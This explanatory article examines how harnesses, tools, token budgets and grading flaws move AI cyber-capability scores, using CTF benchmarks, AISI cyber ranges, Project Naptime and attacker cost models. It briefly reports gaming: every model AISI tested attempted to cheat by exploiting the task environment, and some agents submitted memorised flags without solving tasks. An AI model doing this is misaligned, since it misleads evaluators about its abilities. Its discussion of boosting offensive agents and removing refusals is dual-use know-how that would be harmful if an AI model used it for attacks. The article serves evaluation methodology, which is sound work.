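# How harnesses, tools and test budgets change measured AI cyber capability

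## What a cyber capability score measures

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do computer security work, especially the offensive work of finding weaknesses in software or networks and using them to get in. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, university groups publish sets of tasks, and some governments run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023, often before their release. The public mostly sees the result as a single number, such as the share of tasks a model solved.

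A cyber capability score measures a model together with its test setup. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on a computer. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, returns the output, manages its memory and ends the attempt. If the model writes a command to list the files on a practice server, the harness runs the command and returns the list. The model and harness together make an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both. The score also depends on the tools, the compute that the tester pays for and the safeguards that the developer leaves on. On one test in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, better testing raised the top score from 0.05 to 1.00.

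### Puzzles and practice networks

Most cyber scores come from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security puzzles that an agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. The flag may be in an encrypted file or on a small web server with a flaw. Marking is mechanical. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used Cybench, a set of 39 puzzles from four security competitions. The agent could submit three answers per puzzle, and any answer that contained the flag counted. The score was the mean over three attempts at each puzzle and then over all puzzles. This mean doesn't distinguish an agent that solves half the puzzles every time from one that solves every puzzle half the time, since both score 50%.

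All-or-nothing marking gives no credit to an agent that completes most of a challenge. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan and Vízner (2026) took checkpoints from published solutions to ten challenges and marked agents by the share they reached. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent must carry out a multi-step intrusion. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Its scores include the share of attempts that finish the range and the average number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, a single goal and no deliberately planted route to it. In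 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6 Astra's result counts only the runs that it finished.

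Some testers convert success rates into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* words one such result with its conditions attached: in AISI's setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble AISI's own. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of one.)

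### One run, from prompt to stop

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It starts with the first prompt and ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. For example, an agent that tries ten times to find a flag in a recording of network traffic makes ten runs.

A run starts with a prompt that the tester writes into the harness. The prompt gives the goal, the available tools and the rules. Sometimes it also includes an authorization framing, which states that the security work is permitted, for example as a sanctioned test. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents on Zero Energy were told only the objective and started from a machine with standard security tools and network access, but no login details for the target.

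The model then replies with its first move, such as a command that lists the kinds of traffic in the recording, but it can use only the tools that the harness offers. The harness may also set the format of the reply. In *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the puzzle set, the agent had to include a reflection, a plan update and its reasoning with each command.

The harness now runs the command and returns the result. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a 630-line harness that sends each command to a Linux machine inside a practice network and returns the output. A harness also determines how long a command may run and how much of a long output reaches the model. One cycle of action and returned result is called a turn, so asking for the list of traffic types and getting it back takes one turn.

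The model reads the list and picks its next step, perhaps a closer look at one odd connection. How well it picks depends partly on how much of the run it can still see, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Many harnesses therefore use context compaction, which replaces the older part of a run's record with a summary so the run can continue past that limit. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) triggered compaction once the record passed 130,000 tokens. Happe and Cito instead used a planner that keeps a running task list and gives one job at a time to an executor, whose memory the harness discards after each job. In both designs, a detail from early in the run is still available later only if the harness made room for it and the model wrote it down.

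A run ends when the model submits the right flag, when it gives up, or when the harness stops it. The harness's limits vary considerably between tests. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents had 150 steps to break into a web application and 500 to move on through the internal network, with a two-hour limit in either case. The most common limit is a token budget, which caps how much text, counted in tokens, a model may read and write in one run. A budget of 2.5 million tokens on the traffic puzzle covers both what the model reads from the recording and what it writes. The harness also determines what happens after a wrong answer. *Beyond Success Rate* allowed three submissions, while McFadyen and colleagues report a protocol for cyber tasks in which the agent learned whether it had succeeded and could continue if it had not.

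If the agent reaches the limit while still decoding that odd connection, the run is censored, meaning that it ended before the agent succeeded or gave up. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the agent's ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a cap of 50 million would have censored at least half of its runs, all of which in fact succeeded.

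Since a model makes somewhat different choices each time, testers repeat runs and sometimes report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent runs solves the task. If each run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was the 3 in 10 that AISI observed, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@3 is about 66%. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try three times and needs to succeed only once.

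### What a failed run shows

A failed run shows only that a model, with a given harness, tools and budget, did not solve the task on that occasion. In pilot runs, Happe and Cito tested mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness built for programming tasks, on their practice network, where it got a first foothold but no further. They present this as an observation about one pairing of harness and model at one point in time.

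Sometimes a low score has nothing to do with the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice security questions. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting the model rejected any limit below 16, so every question returned an error message. The 0.3% came from marking software that picked stray letters out of those messages. With the limit at 16, the score was 81.4%. Anthropic advises testers that a 0% pass rate over many runs is most often a sign of a broken task.

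Other failures are real but don't show that the model lacks the skill being tested. Mythos Preview at first could not finish Cooling Tower, an AISI range about industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A later version of the model solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, though that does not prove that the earlier version could have.

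Let p(m, s) be the chance that model m solves a task in setup s, where s covers everything from the prompt to the budget. A tester who sees x successes in n runs estimates p(m, s) as x/n, which can be too high or too low by luck. For 3 successes in 10 runs, an exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the highest p(m, s) over all the setups that a capable attacker could build and pay for. If the tested setup is one of those, its p(m, s) cannot exceed that maximum. A score therefore estimates how the model does in the tested setup and, sampling luck and false successes aside, gives a lower bound on what the model can do at its best.

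Elicitation closes that distance by using prompts, tools, harness design, larger budgets or light further training to get a trained model to show what it can do. Giving the agent in the traffic puzzle a proper traffic-analysis program is one example. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded test score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model and raised its success rate on AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The gap before that work was therefore at least that large, but its full size is unknown because measuring it would require the best possible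 setup.

A censored run, one that stops at its token limit, is a reason to try a larger budget, but the larger budget may not help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the tested model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on 19% of the Cybench tasks it failed, and doubling the limit changed almost nothing. However, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's own tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

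AISI wrote that its Zero Energy findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This seems right for the models' skill on the range as built. But the range was easier than designed, because a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no human defenders. The findings are therefore not a floor for attacks on a well-defended company, and a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading them that way. Subtracting one model's lower bound from another's is also unreliable. If model A scores 40% and model B 30% in the same harness, B may still be the stronger of the two in a harness that suits it.

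### Successes that did not come from the skill

The argument for a lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Submitting the correct flag doesn't prove that the agent solved the task as intended. The agent may have found the string in a file the task's builder forgot to hide, remembered the solution from training data, looked it up, or guessed.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, measured how often agents recover a flag without first exploiting the target. They ran six models on 240 CTF challenges from four benchmarks, for a total of 1,435 attempts. Two AI judges then used each run's record to determine where the flag first appeared and whether an exploit came before it. Depending on the benchmark, an exploit came first for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. Security researchers who re-judged a sample of 92 cases mostly agreed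 with the AI judges. The criterion is strict, though. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in its own reasoning, which may be the very skill a cryptography puzzle is meant to test. The share of illegitimate solves is therefore probably smaller than the range suggests, but not negligible.

An agent can also go outside the task, which AISI calls cheating. Every model AISI tested for this behaviour attempted it. A model that exploits the task's environment can appear to have solved a hard problem it never tackled.

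Both errors can occur in the same test. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3 of model costs and counted unfinished attempts as failures. Their raw flag counts include some unearned solves and, because of the spending limit, may leave out others that would have succeeded with a larger budget. Whether such a score overstates or understates the skill depends on which error is larger.

### The choices that move a score

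Seven choices account for most of the movement. Roughly in the order in which a tester meets them, they are:

1. The tools that the agent can call.
2. The agent loop, meaning how the harness prompts the model, returns output and trims the record.
3. The budget: tokens, turns, hours and the number of attempts.
4. The outside information within reach, such as web access, which may turn up a published solution to an old puzzle.
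5. How the test deals with refusals. A model that declines a task scores the same zero as one that cannot do it. Testers may add an authorization framing, or ask the developer for a helpful-only variant, a version of the model made to comply with requests that the released version would refuse.
6. Human help. Expert steering is guidance that a skilled person gives the agent during a run, for example advice to abandon a dead end. The Zero Energy agents had none, and AISI notes that it could improve the results.
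7. Faults in the environment. A server that never started fails every agent, and a flag left in a readable file can pass an agent that exploited nothing.

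## How better testing raised published scores

In 2024, two teams re-ran published cyber tests with better harnesses and reported far higher scores than the original testers had. The teams were Project Zero, a Google group that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Both also ran some of their models in the old setup, so readers can separate the effect of better testing from the effect of newer models.

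### Meta's memory tests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit security flaws in small programs, most of them randomly generated so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, a C program copies the user's input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length, so input that is too long overwrites a neighbouring number. A model scored 0.5 for changing that number and 1.0 for changing it to a value in a required range. The memory-corruption tests covered a wider variety of errors, and a model scored 1 if its input crashed the program and 0 if it didn't.

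Bhatt and colleagues gave each model a program's full source code and asked for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a single field for the answer. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was nearly right. They queried each model several times but averaged the scores, so a single success earned only partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tests. The team concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

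The evidence didn't fully support that conclusion, since a real attacker would not work under those restrictions. The benchmark doesn't require them. Bhatt and colleagues wanted it to stay neutral about the system around the model, which allowed another team to use a different harness on the same programs.

### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand of Project Zero described Project Naptime, a harness that lets a model work roughly as a human security researcher does. It has four tools. A code browser looks up parts of the program, a Python interpreter does exact calculations, and a debugger runs the program on a chosen input and shows what happens inside it. The model uses the fourth tool to report success or give up. Each run had up to 16 steps.

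When the model reported success, a separate component checked the claim automatically, usually by testing whether the program crashed, so a plausible but wrong answer scored nothing. The check also made repeated attempts useful, because it showed which of ten answers worked. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that the model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but they found this highly inefficient, so they gave it several independent runs.

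They also repeated Meta's original test, once per program and then with more attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores were:

| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt and a crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
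| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In the two memory-corruption columns, every row from the third down includes the crash detector.

### Taking the buffer-overflow result apart

The re-run of Meta's test gave 0.02, close to the published 0.05. Twenty attempts with the same prompt raised the score to 0.20, but every success earned only half a mark. In each, the model's input happened to have a length within the right four-byte range but didn't set the number to the required value. The 0.20 therefore came from half marks on about 40% of the programs. Glazunov and Brand expected this approach to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they added.

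With one attempt, the Naptime harness raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71. Using Meta's prompt, ten attempts instead of one raised it from 0.02 to 0.12. Adding these gains of 0.69 and 0.10 to the starting score gives 0.81, but Naptime with ten attempts scored 1.00. Repetition helps more when each attempt has a real chance of success, and Naptime's tools provided that chance. The harness therefore accounts for 0.69 of the rise if it is counted first and 0.88 if the ten attempts are counted first.

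Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of "up to 20x", from Meta's score of 0.05 to 1.00. Measured from their own reproduction, the improvement is 50-fold. When the starting score is this close to zero, small differences in it change the ratio greatly, so the scores themselves are a better guide.

The Naptime harness helped only models that could use it. With 20 attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 in Naptime, while GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.20 to 1.00. Glazunov and Brand say smaller models struggle to do every step correctly in one run, from requesting the source code to writing valid Python, running the program and reporting the result.

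Low scores were partly due to the prompt. Meta's wording didn't mention that the task required exploiting a memory flaw, and Naptime's prompt at first left this out too. Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with 20 attempts in Naptime. The researchers then added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0. With the same tools, Flash's score rose to as much as 0.72, so many of its earlier failures probably came from not understanding the task. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 1.00 without the added sentence.

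### A crash detector and an easy way out

In the memory-corruption tests, the first large gain came from a change in grading. If a program writes to the wrong place in memory but keeps running, the model gets no credit for a real memory error. Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects a memory error. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 with Meta's prompt unchanged.

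From that new starting point, the harness and the extra attempts had little effect separately but a large effect together. Naptime with one attempt added 0.04 and 20 attempts with Meta's prompt added 0.10, but 20 attempts in Naptime added 0.44. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger Google model, Naptime lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.26 at one attempt but raised it from 0.35 to 0.60 at 20 attempts. A tester who compared the two setups only on single attempts would have found Naptime useless or slightly harmful.

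Part of GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.76 came from a flaw in the test. When Glazunov and Brand reviewed the results, they noticed that some of the generated programs contained a helper function that halted the program whenever it met an unexpected character. A model could trigger this crash without finding any memory error. With that check removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which put it in the lead.

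The headline 20-fold gain comes from the more favourable of the two categories. On the corrected memory-corruption programs, GPT-4 Turbo's score still rose substantially, from 0.12 in Meta's setup to 0.55. The introduction also compares the score of 0.76 on the uncorrected programs with 0.24, the previous top score, although GPT-4 Turbo's own published score was 0.16.

Glazunov and Brand disagreed with Meta's team much more about what the models could do on these programs than about their usefulness in real attacks. They wrote that such exercises always contain a bug, which the model always reaches through the same kind of input, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look. In their opinion, these tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work.

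### InterCode-CTF, from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. Such puzzles require trial and error, and *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the software behind the set, notes that humans and agents usually can't solve one in a single attempt.

Before Palisade's re-test, three teams had published scores on the set. Its creators, Yang and colleagues (2023), found that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, and concluded in *Language Agents as Hackers* that language agents could not perform multi-step security tasks "out-of-the-box". In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 models solved 24 of 81 tasks. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes the strongest of them, Gemini Ultra 1.0, as only marginally ahead of an open model from Salesforce. In September 2024, *EnIGMA*, an agent with interactive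 tools for debugging programs and connecting to servers, solved 72 of 100. Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%).

Palisade left out 15 tasks as unsolvable, 12 of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. This was reasonable, but it raised Palisade's percentage. If the omitted tasks count as failures, Palisade solved 81 of 100, and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 percentage points to 9.

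Palisade also tested several OpenAI models on its 85 tasks in a setup modelled on the original one. In that setup, an agent had ten actions per task and saw only its last five, with at most 500 characters of each result. Palisade's final harness gave the agent 30 turns, the full history of its actions and results, longer results and more preinstalled security tools. The model also wrote down its reasoning before each action, a method called ReAct. Partway through a task, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, wrote a plan for GPT-4o to carry out.

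| Model | Harness | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original design | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original design | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Original design | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original design | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Original design | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, planning for itself | Palisade's | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview | Palisade's | 5 | 81 |

Little of the rise from GPT-4's 40 tasks to 81 came from newer models. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 but did worse in the original design. o1-preview solved only nine more tasks than GPT-4 in that design, and its plans added only two to the final result. GPT-4o went from 43 tasks with ten attempts in the original design to 79 with five attempts in Palisade's, a rise of 36 that came from the change in testing.

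Palisade's headline comparison with DeepMind's 29% is much less informative. Turtayev and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so both the model family and the harness changed between the 29% and 95% results. The comparison therefore doesn't show how far DeepMind had underestimated Gemini 1.0.

No single component accounts for the result. When Palisade removed or weakened one component at a time, the agent solved eight fewer tasks with the original way of parsing commands, four fewer with 10 turns instead of 30, and three fewer each without the planning step, the extra packages or the long time limit on commands. These losses total 21 tasks, but Palisade's best result was 38 tasks above GPT-4o's ten attempts in the original design. Some of that gap must come from changes that Palisade did not test separately, such as the written reasoning and the longer record. The remaining components probably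 also made up for part of what was removed. For example, an agent with 30 turns can find its way around a missing package. In Naptime, by contrast, the tools and attempts strengthened each other.

Palisade's agent occasionally submitted flags that belonged to unrelated tasks, so Turtayev and colleagues suspected that some solutions were in the models' training data. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine tasks right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the researchers took to mean that the tasks were straightforward. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark but that the improvement was genuine. Comparing GPT-4o's scores in the two harnesses supports their conclusion because the model had the same training in both, although more turns also give a model more chances to recall a flag.

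Turtayev and colleagues also wrote that language models had "surpassed the high school level in offensive cybersecurity", but this set of 85 tasks is limited evidence for that claim. Only three tasks were in the categories for exploiting programs and websites, while 29 tested general skills. The 100% that they report for program exploitation comes from solving the only task in that category.

### How general the gains are

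Both re-tests raised the score of an unchanged model by a wide margin, so a low published score can reflect the test rather than the model. They don't show how often this happens. The original setups were unusually restrictive and the tasks were easy, which left a lot of room for improvement.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a later exercise on InterCode-CTF that found much less room for improvement. Government institutes ran two open models on 79 of the tasks, with a baseline that included command-line and Python tools, 2.5 million tokens per run and ten attempts per task. The models succeeded in about 57% and 68% of attempts. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning produced slightly lower scores. Removing one tool at a time had no significant effect, since the agents mostly did the same work with another. The scores may be too low, because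 the institutes found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. Even so, the pattern suggests that giving basic tools to a model that had none matters far more than adjusting a setup that already works.

The success did not carry over to harder puzzles. The same two models succeeded in only about 8% and 10% of attempts on Cybench, and the choice of benchmark affected their scores more than any setting the institutes varied. EnIGMA had solved 72 of 100 InterCode-CTF tasks in 2024. *CTFusion* (2026) paired it with the newer GPT-4.1 and allowed three attempts per task, and it reached 19% on the harder NYU CTF Bench. In live competitions with new puzzles, GPT-4.1 averaged 7% across the agents and prompts tested.

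The closest later comparison on memory errors is *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2025), which tested models on real software, using 14 flaws that competition organisers had planted in the web server Nginx. It gave each model the files containing the flaw, named the type of crash to cause and allowed up to 15 attempts, with AddressSanitizer checking the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.99 on Naptime's buffer overflows, triggered 4 of the 14. The harness had no debugger, so the drop isn't due to difficulty alone. But o1-preview triggered 13. The choice of model mattered much more here than on InterCode-CTF, where a better model had added almost nothing to Palisade's near-perfect score.

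Easy puzzles no longer measure the strongest systems well. Researchers now use InterCode tasks to test small models that run on local machines, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026). Good harnesses have become ordinary products. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every CTF challenge it was given in under an hour each. The whole set cost less than $20, and the prompts contained no real security knowledge. But in April 2026, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* judged that AI still could not solve most challenges on its own at the hardest competitions, such as DEF CON.

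The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Cybench scores of 17% to 27% for four models with ten attempts per task. It treats these scores as evidence of the limits of "frontier LLMs" in professional-level security work, an inference still being made after Naptime undermined it. Results from four models in one setup can't support such a general claim, and a better harness might have raised the models' scores.

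## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Meta's restrictive setup was a poor test of GPT-4 Turbo's best performance, but it could have been useful for other questions, such as whether the next model handles the same prompt better. Testers therefore need to decide what they want to learn before choosing a harness or a budget. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's best-practice guide for outside testers, likewise covers the objectives of an evaluation right after its scope.

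### Four purposes

Some developers have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of skill, so they need to estimate the most that the model can do. They should fix the tasks and the pass mark in advance, then improve the tools and harness, raise the budget and remove refusals as far as they can. A genuine success in one credible setup is enough to show that the model has reached that level, but a failure doesn't show that it hasn't. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises testers to report a lower bound if scores are still rising when they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible.

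To rank models, a test must use the same tasks, scoring and budget for all of them, and the same harness or small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. The tester must not tune the setup for any one model, but should still improve the shared setup before the comparison starts, because a bad harness can hide real differences. Meta's buffer-overflow prompt, for example, hid nearly all of the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo that appeared with the Naptime harness. If each model gets its own optimised harness, OpenAI recommends labelling the result a comparison of systems.

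AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. To measure a trend, testers have to keep the whole setup the same, including the software that runs the tasks. When METR, a non-profit that estimates AI time horizons, expanded its tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it reported the change and re-tested models in the new setup. But a fixed setup becomes outdated. AISI's time-horizon estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and one OpenAI model's median run on Zero Energy used about 29 times as many. If newer models can make use of much larger budgets, a small fixed budget will make progress look slower than it is.

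A tester may also want to know what a particular kind of attacker, such as a lone criminal with a few hundred dollars, could do with a model. The tester then keeps the attacker's limits fixed and tries to get the best performance possible within them.

One run rarely serves all four purposes, because a change that helps with one often spoils another. If a company builds a better harness every year for its ceiling test, its scores will rise even if its models don't improve, so they can't show a trend in the models. A budget of 100 million tokens is sensible for a ceiling but shows little about what a criminal who can pay for only one million could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the lack of standard elicitation methods makes CTF results hard to compare between developers. In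 an earlier report on capability assessments, it asked for both proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models. Testers will usually need separate runs to provide both.

A single run at the largest budget can also give the score at every smaller budget, provided that the tester records when each success came and the agent doesn't pace itself according to its limit. A ranking would still need a separate run in a shared harness.

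### Describing the assumed attacker

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. The most important factors in designing a test are the attacker's skill, money and compute, and whether a failed attempt can be repeated.

The UK's AI Security Institute divides skill into the technical ability to apply elicitation techniques and the security expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the output. A programmer with no security background might build an excellent harness and still not notice that the agent is pursuing an approach that won't work. The skill a test assumes therefore determines who may write the prompts and the harness, and whether experts should steer the agent during the test.

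When the budget is set in money, a limit per run isn't enough, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will pay c/p dollars per success on average. At $20 per run and a 5% success rate, that is $400. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost, since a low success rate may still matter if the attacker can afford the repeated runs.

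Compute should be considered separately because an attacker can use it before an attack as well as during one. Anyone who can download a model's weights, its trained parameters, can also train it further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks, therefore ties the effort testers put into eliciting a model's capabilities to the access attackers will have. It gives further training as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

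The $400 figure also assumes that the attacker can start again after a failure. This is true of a program copied to the attacker's own machine, but not of a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses, where the attacker may have only a 5% chance of success.

A usable description of the attacker might be a person with undergraduate security training and no machine-learning skills who has a commercial coding agent and $500 per target, can rehearse on a copy of the software, and gets one try at the live system. Companies' published thresholds are seldom this specific. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of six firms, Amazon names a "moderately skilled actor" with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive security. Microsoft refers to low- and medium-skilled people at its High level and adds well-resourced experts at its Critical level. OpenAI and Meta mostly describe what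 a system can do automatically, and Anthropic names no attacker. The Forum observes that the frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

### What $36 of computing adds

Attackers can improve an agent as well as use it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much improvement a small budget buys. They argue that security work suits this kind of improvement because success is usually obvious and can pay well. Their hypothetical attacker had 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for under $36, with no stronger model, extra knowledge or human advice to draw on. Excluding outside help means any gain can be attributed to the model, which matters in debates about a developer's legal responsibility for foreseeable changes to its models.

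The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, a harness built for CTF tasks. From InterCode-CTF's 100 tasks they dropped 10 as unsolvable, used 54 to develop improvements and kept 36 for testing. They compared five changes that an attacker could make:

| Change | When the attacker spends the compute | Possible without a reset? | Cost or extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the task again | During the attack | No | Up to 33 attempts per task in 8 GPU-hours |
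| Allow more turns per run | During the attack | Yes | Gains stopped at 40 turns (2.5 GPU-hours) |
| Have the model rewrite the prompt after each failure | During the attack | No | Up to 15 rounds in 8 GPU-hours |
| Train the model on its own successful runs | Before the attack | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test |
| Have the model redesign the agent's workflow | Before the attack | Yes | About 2 GPU-hours per round, plus the final test |

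Without any of these changes, the agent solved a task with an average probability of 0.58 in one run of up to 20 turns. The best strategy within the budget raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms. A 40% rise would bring it to about 0.81, a gain of 23 percentage points, or roughly eight more of the 36 test tasks. The $36 budget covered the whole test set, or about a dollar per task.

Rewriting the prompt did best. After each failure, the model read the record of its latest attempt and added advice for the next one to its prompt. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from plain repetition understates the threat. The understatement seems small in their results, where most of the gain came from being able to try again. After ten tries, prompt rewriting left 6.7 tasks unsolved on average and plain repetition left 7.0, and the gap stayed below one task throughout.

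In tests by Wei and colleagues, some kinds of preparation helped an attacker that couldn't reset the target, but far less than repetition helped one that could. They represented the no-reset case by counting only one attempt per task, which rules out repetition and prompt rewriting. A single run left 16.2 tasks unsolved on average. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 turns reduced that to 15.1, and two rounds of workflow redesign reduced it to 13.2. They report that training on the model's own successes helped on the test tasks, but their failure counts don't show this, with 16.8 tasks unsolved after five passes over the training data and 16.6 after ten.

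Scoring a single attempt is only a rough model of a target where past attempts have lasting effects, because the puzzles did not lock accounts or alert anyone. A real network might also react during the run, which would make extra turns less useful.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to harder tasks either. Wei and colleagues made the fixed-budget comparison only on the easy InterCode-CTF puzzles. In 20-turn runs, the same agent solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks in the full Cybench set and 6.5 of the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. Raising the turn limit from 10 to 30 added less than one Cybench task and less than two NYU tasks, though repeated attempts did raise the scores on both sets. A small budget can evidently help a lot when a model already solves about half the tasks, but the study provides much less evidence that it would when a model solves almost none.

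The study's practical advice holds whatever the exact figure. Testers should at least raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. None of the seven earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues compared let the agent rewrite its prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its workflow. Real attackers could go further than the study did, for example by adding web access or correcting the prompt by hand.

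### Before a developer rules a threshold out

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

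To judge whether a model falls short of these levels, OpenAI commits to approximating the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could elicit. It promises to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks, and the best harnesses available at the time. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and says it will reassess as techniques improve.

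The decision procedure partly conflicts with that caution. Every covered model takes automated tests with preset pass marks. If it scores below the marks, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation by experts or outside testers. A lower bound below a pass mark doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, unless the mark is well below the dangerous level. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, but its section on threshold decisions gives no size for the margin between the pass marks and the dangerous level.

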